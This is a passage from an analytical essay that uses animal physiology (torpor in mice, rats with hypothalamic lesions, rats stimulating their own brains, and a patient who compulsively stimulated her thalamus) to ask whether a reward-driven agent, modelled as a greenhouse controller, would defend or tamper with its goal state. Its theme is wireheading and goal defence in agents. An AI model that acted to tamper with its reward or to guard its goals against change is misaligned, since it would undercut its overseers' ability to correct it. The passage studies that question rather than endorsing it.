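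The chipmunk gave up its low temperature instead of defending it. A greenhouse controller that worked this way would ignore a mild frost, then reset its target to 20 °C when the greenhouse came close to freezing. An agent that has lowered its target might therefore restore the old one when seriously threatened, which neither the inertness claim nor the defence claim predicts.

### Reacting less instead of aiming lower

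Mice short of food can enter daily torpor, a drop in temperature and metabolism that lasts minutes to hours. Sunagawa and Takahashi (2016), in *Hypometabolism during Daily Torpor in Mice*, fasted mice at various room temperatures and estimated how their temperature control changed. The mice mostly responded less to the cold, rather than aiming for a much lower temperature. Their set-point fell by only 3.79 °C, but the sensitivity of their heating response fell by 91.5%.

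In the greenhouse, this would be like multiplying the drive by 0.085. Suppose the controller uses the drive-reduction rule with a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.01 for every action, and the forecast gives a 20% chance of a frost that would cool the house by 2 °C. At full sensitivity, the expected loss from doing nothing in advance is about 0.015, which is more than the penalty, so the controller closes the vents. At the reduced sensitivity, the expected loss is only about 0.004, so the controller leaves the vents open. It no longer has an anticipatory defence, but it would still react to a frost by heating the house, because each degree of heating gives a reward of 0.017, which is more than the penalty.

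Torpid mice still react to severe cold. *Turn it off and on again* reports that they usually stay about two degrees warmer than their surroundings but defend a minimum body temperature of 16 to 19 °C. Ambler, Pickering and Swoap (2026), in *Hot take on a cool topic*, also list a lower defended minimum among the changes that produce torpor. Both descriptions fit a modest fall in the estimated set-point, because an animal that heats itself weakly can get much colder than its set-point before its heat production balances its losses. The review also questions whether the body has a temperature set-point at all.

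### Rats that keep to a lower weight

A rat with damage to its lateral hypothalamus, a brain area involved in feeding, at first refuses food and water. It recovers in stages, starting with wet and tasty food, and usually ends up thin. In 1970 Terry Powley and Richard Keesey kept some rats at a reduced weight before damaging this area, and found that these rats recovered sooner. They proposed that the damage lowers the set-point for body weight. A rat of normal weight would then stop eating because its weight was above the new set-point.

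For example, if a 400 g rat's set-point drops to 300 g, it has 100 g to lose before it has a reason to eat. A rat that has already slimmed to 320 g has only 20 g to lose. (A thinner rat might also have recovered sooner just because it was hungrier.)

Later work supported the idea that the change lasts. Milam, Stern and colleagues (1980), in *Effect of lateral hypothalamic lesions on regulation of body weight and adiposity*, damaged the lateral hypothalamus in obese and lean rats at 10 weeks of age. The rats lost weight, then stayed below the weight of undamaged rats until the experiment ended at 32 weeks, the obese rats at 74.5% and the lean rats at 78.3%. Mitchel and Keesey (1977), in *Defense of a lowered weight maintenance level by lateral hypothamically lesioned rats*, restricted the food of rats with the same damage, then fed them again, and interpreted the result as defence of the lower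 weight.

A drug can have a similar effect without a brain lesion. Hebert, Licursi and colleagues (2014), in *Single Rapamycin Administration Induces Prolonged Downward Shift in Defended Body Weight*, found that one injection of rapamycin made rats eat less for several days but kept their weight down for at least ten weeks. A second injection two weeks after the first lowered their weight further. The researchers hope that changing the set-point might help people lose weight, since the body otherwise resists dieting.

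Rats didn't evolve to cope with a lesion or an injection, so these cases resemble a controller whose target changes by accident more closely than hibernation does. But the rats didn't choose the change, and they couldn't have known that an injection would alter their weight, so we can't tell from their failure to resist the change whether they would have accepted it.

Other results are hard to reconcile with the set-point explanation. Mufson and Wampler (1972), in *Weight regulation with palatable food and liquids in rats*, found that rats with the same kind of damage ate more than undamaged rats, and became heavier, if they had very tasty food and enough water. A fixed, lowered set-point should have prevented this. Lesions in this area can also cut nerve fibres that pass through it and leave rats with sensory and movement problems, so part of the original weight loss may be unrelated to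 a target.

Rats with damage to a different part of the hypothalamus become fat. *Gordon C. Kennedy and the Lipostatic Control of Eating* (Levitsky, 2016) describes a 1953 experiment by Kennedy in which such rats returned to overeating after forced dieting, as though they were defending their higher weight. But when Kennedy mixed their food half and half with clay, two of these fat rats ate less and lost weight, while the one normal rat in the comparison hardly changed. The fat rats returned to their high weight on ordinary food. The experiment was tiny, but it suggests that an animal may defend a level when food is pleasant and stop defending it when eating becomes unpleasant.

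A defender of set-points can answer that the set-point itself depends on the food. That may be true, but it makes the theory much harder to test. *The Rise and Fall of Physiological Theories* (2022) criticises how researchers expanded the idea from one set-point to several, which let it "explain" a wide range of behaviour. A rat could also settle at a stable weight, and return to it, because eating and energy use happen to balance there, as heat gain and loss do in the greenhouse with the constant stove. Weight studies of this kind are therefore a less direct test than cooling a marmot's hypothalamus.

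### Rats that stimulate their own brains

Late in 1953, an experimenter in the psychologist Donald Hebb's laboratory sent a small electric current through an electrode in a rat's brain whenever the rat approached one corner of an enclosure. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a review from the University of Michigan, recounts that the experimenter had more or less expected the rat to avoid the corner, but it kept going back.

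*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the discovery that electrical brain stimulation can be rewarding, and later experiments let rats control the current by stepping on a pedal. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that without any current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in its first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. When the current was rewarding, the rate rose to at least 200 an hour, and it reached 7,000 at the most effective sites.

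Olds and his colleagues measured how much pain the rats would endure for brain stimulation. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at a lever on the other side. The experimenters gradually increased the shock to its feet until it stopped crossing. Well-fed rats seeking brain stimulation endured far more pain than rats seeking food after 24 hours without eating, and Olds judged that their drive was in some cases at least twice as strong.

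The rats also remembered where to get the current. In a maze, they took over 100 seconds on average to reach it on their first run of the first day, but only 12 seconds on the first run of the fourth day. They hadn't had any stimulation yet that day, so a recent jolt couldn't have been driving them.

One rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed a lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours without a break, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. This must have left little time for eating. But the grid experiment compared fed rats seeking current with hungry rats seeking food, so it doesn't show how often a hungry rat would choose current over a meal.

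The grid experiment shows that rats will accept pain to reach the source of stimulation, and an agent that defends its satisfaction needs that willingness. But the rats got the reward as soon as they crossed, and nobody was threatening the lever, so the experiment didn't test anticipatory defence.

The rats also kept their other drives. With electrodes at some brain sites, they pressed faster when hungry. A castrated male with an electrode in another area stopped pressing as his hormone levels fell, even at much higher currents, and started again after testosterone injections. Because a rat's wish for stimulation can depend on hunger or hormones, its behaviour is a poor guide to what an agent with a single goal would do, such as the greenhouse controller, which regulates only temperature.

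### Does the stimulation satisfy?

Wanting something means feeling drawn to get it, and satisfaction would end that pull, at least for a while. By that test, stimulating the hypothalamus seems to produce continued wanting. After its first jolt, a rat with a well-placed electrode sniffed around the box and handled whatever it found until it pressed the pedal again. It then kept pressing and slowed only when it was exhausted.

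Stimulation nearer the front of the brain looked more like satisfaction. One rat with an electrode there pressed about 1,000 times an hour when it had access for only an hour a day. With 24-hour access, it pressed about 1,000 times in total, or roughly 42 times an hour. The rat pressed much less often when access was unlimited, which fits the inertness claim better, although it didn't stop.

At some sites, current that made a rat hungrier was also rewarding. Olds used these results to argue against the theory, then widely accepted, that reward is only a reduction in drive, since under that theory making a rat hungrier shouldn't be rewarding. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate in response to stimulation also stimulated itself at a high rate. Olds allowed that the current might also relieve some other drive,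 or reach separate hunger and reward areas that lay close together.

These rats are therefore a poor model of a self-satisfied agent that follows the drive-reduction rule, which has no more reward to collect. A rat that presses tens of thousands of times behaves more like the controller with the standing bonus, which gets a reward at every step.

Rats can't report what they feel, but people with electrodes in comparable places have sometimes described "extreme euphoria", according to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*. However, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes two patients and concludes that people will stimulate some brain areas very often for reasons other than pleasure. A high rate of pressing is therefore weak evidence of pleasure and even weaker evidence of satisfaction.

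### A patient who asked for limits

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, but she soon noticed that it also produced erotic sensations. She kept it on continuously at 75% of maximum strength and often added short bursts at full strength. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes a long passage from the case report describing what followed.

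At the worst point, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and family commitments. The finger she used to turn the dial developed a chronic ulcer. She carried on despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat, and often tampered with the device to increase the current. During stimulation, the left side of her body became weak and numb, and her verbal abilities got worse.

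The tampering was an attempt to get more stimulation, so it doesn't show that she was protecting what she already had or suggest that she was satisfied. In her last two years of use before the report, she also had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, drank water compulsively and became almost completely inactive. She had stopped doing most other things but still used the device compulsively, so her inactivity doesn't support the inertness claim.

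At times she begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, and each time she demanded it back after a short break, which was a reactive defence. Asking for limits was the opposite of anticipatory defence, because she was acting in advance to restrict her own stimulation. The report doesn't explain why she asked, but she had other needs that the current didn't meet, and by then it was clearly harming her. An agent whose only goal is a high reward or a low stored drive would have no such reason to ask for help.
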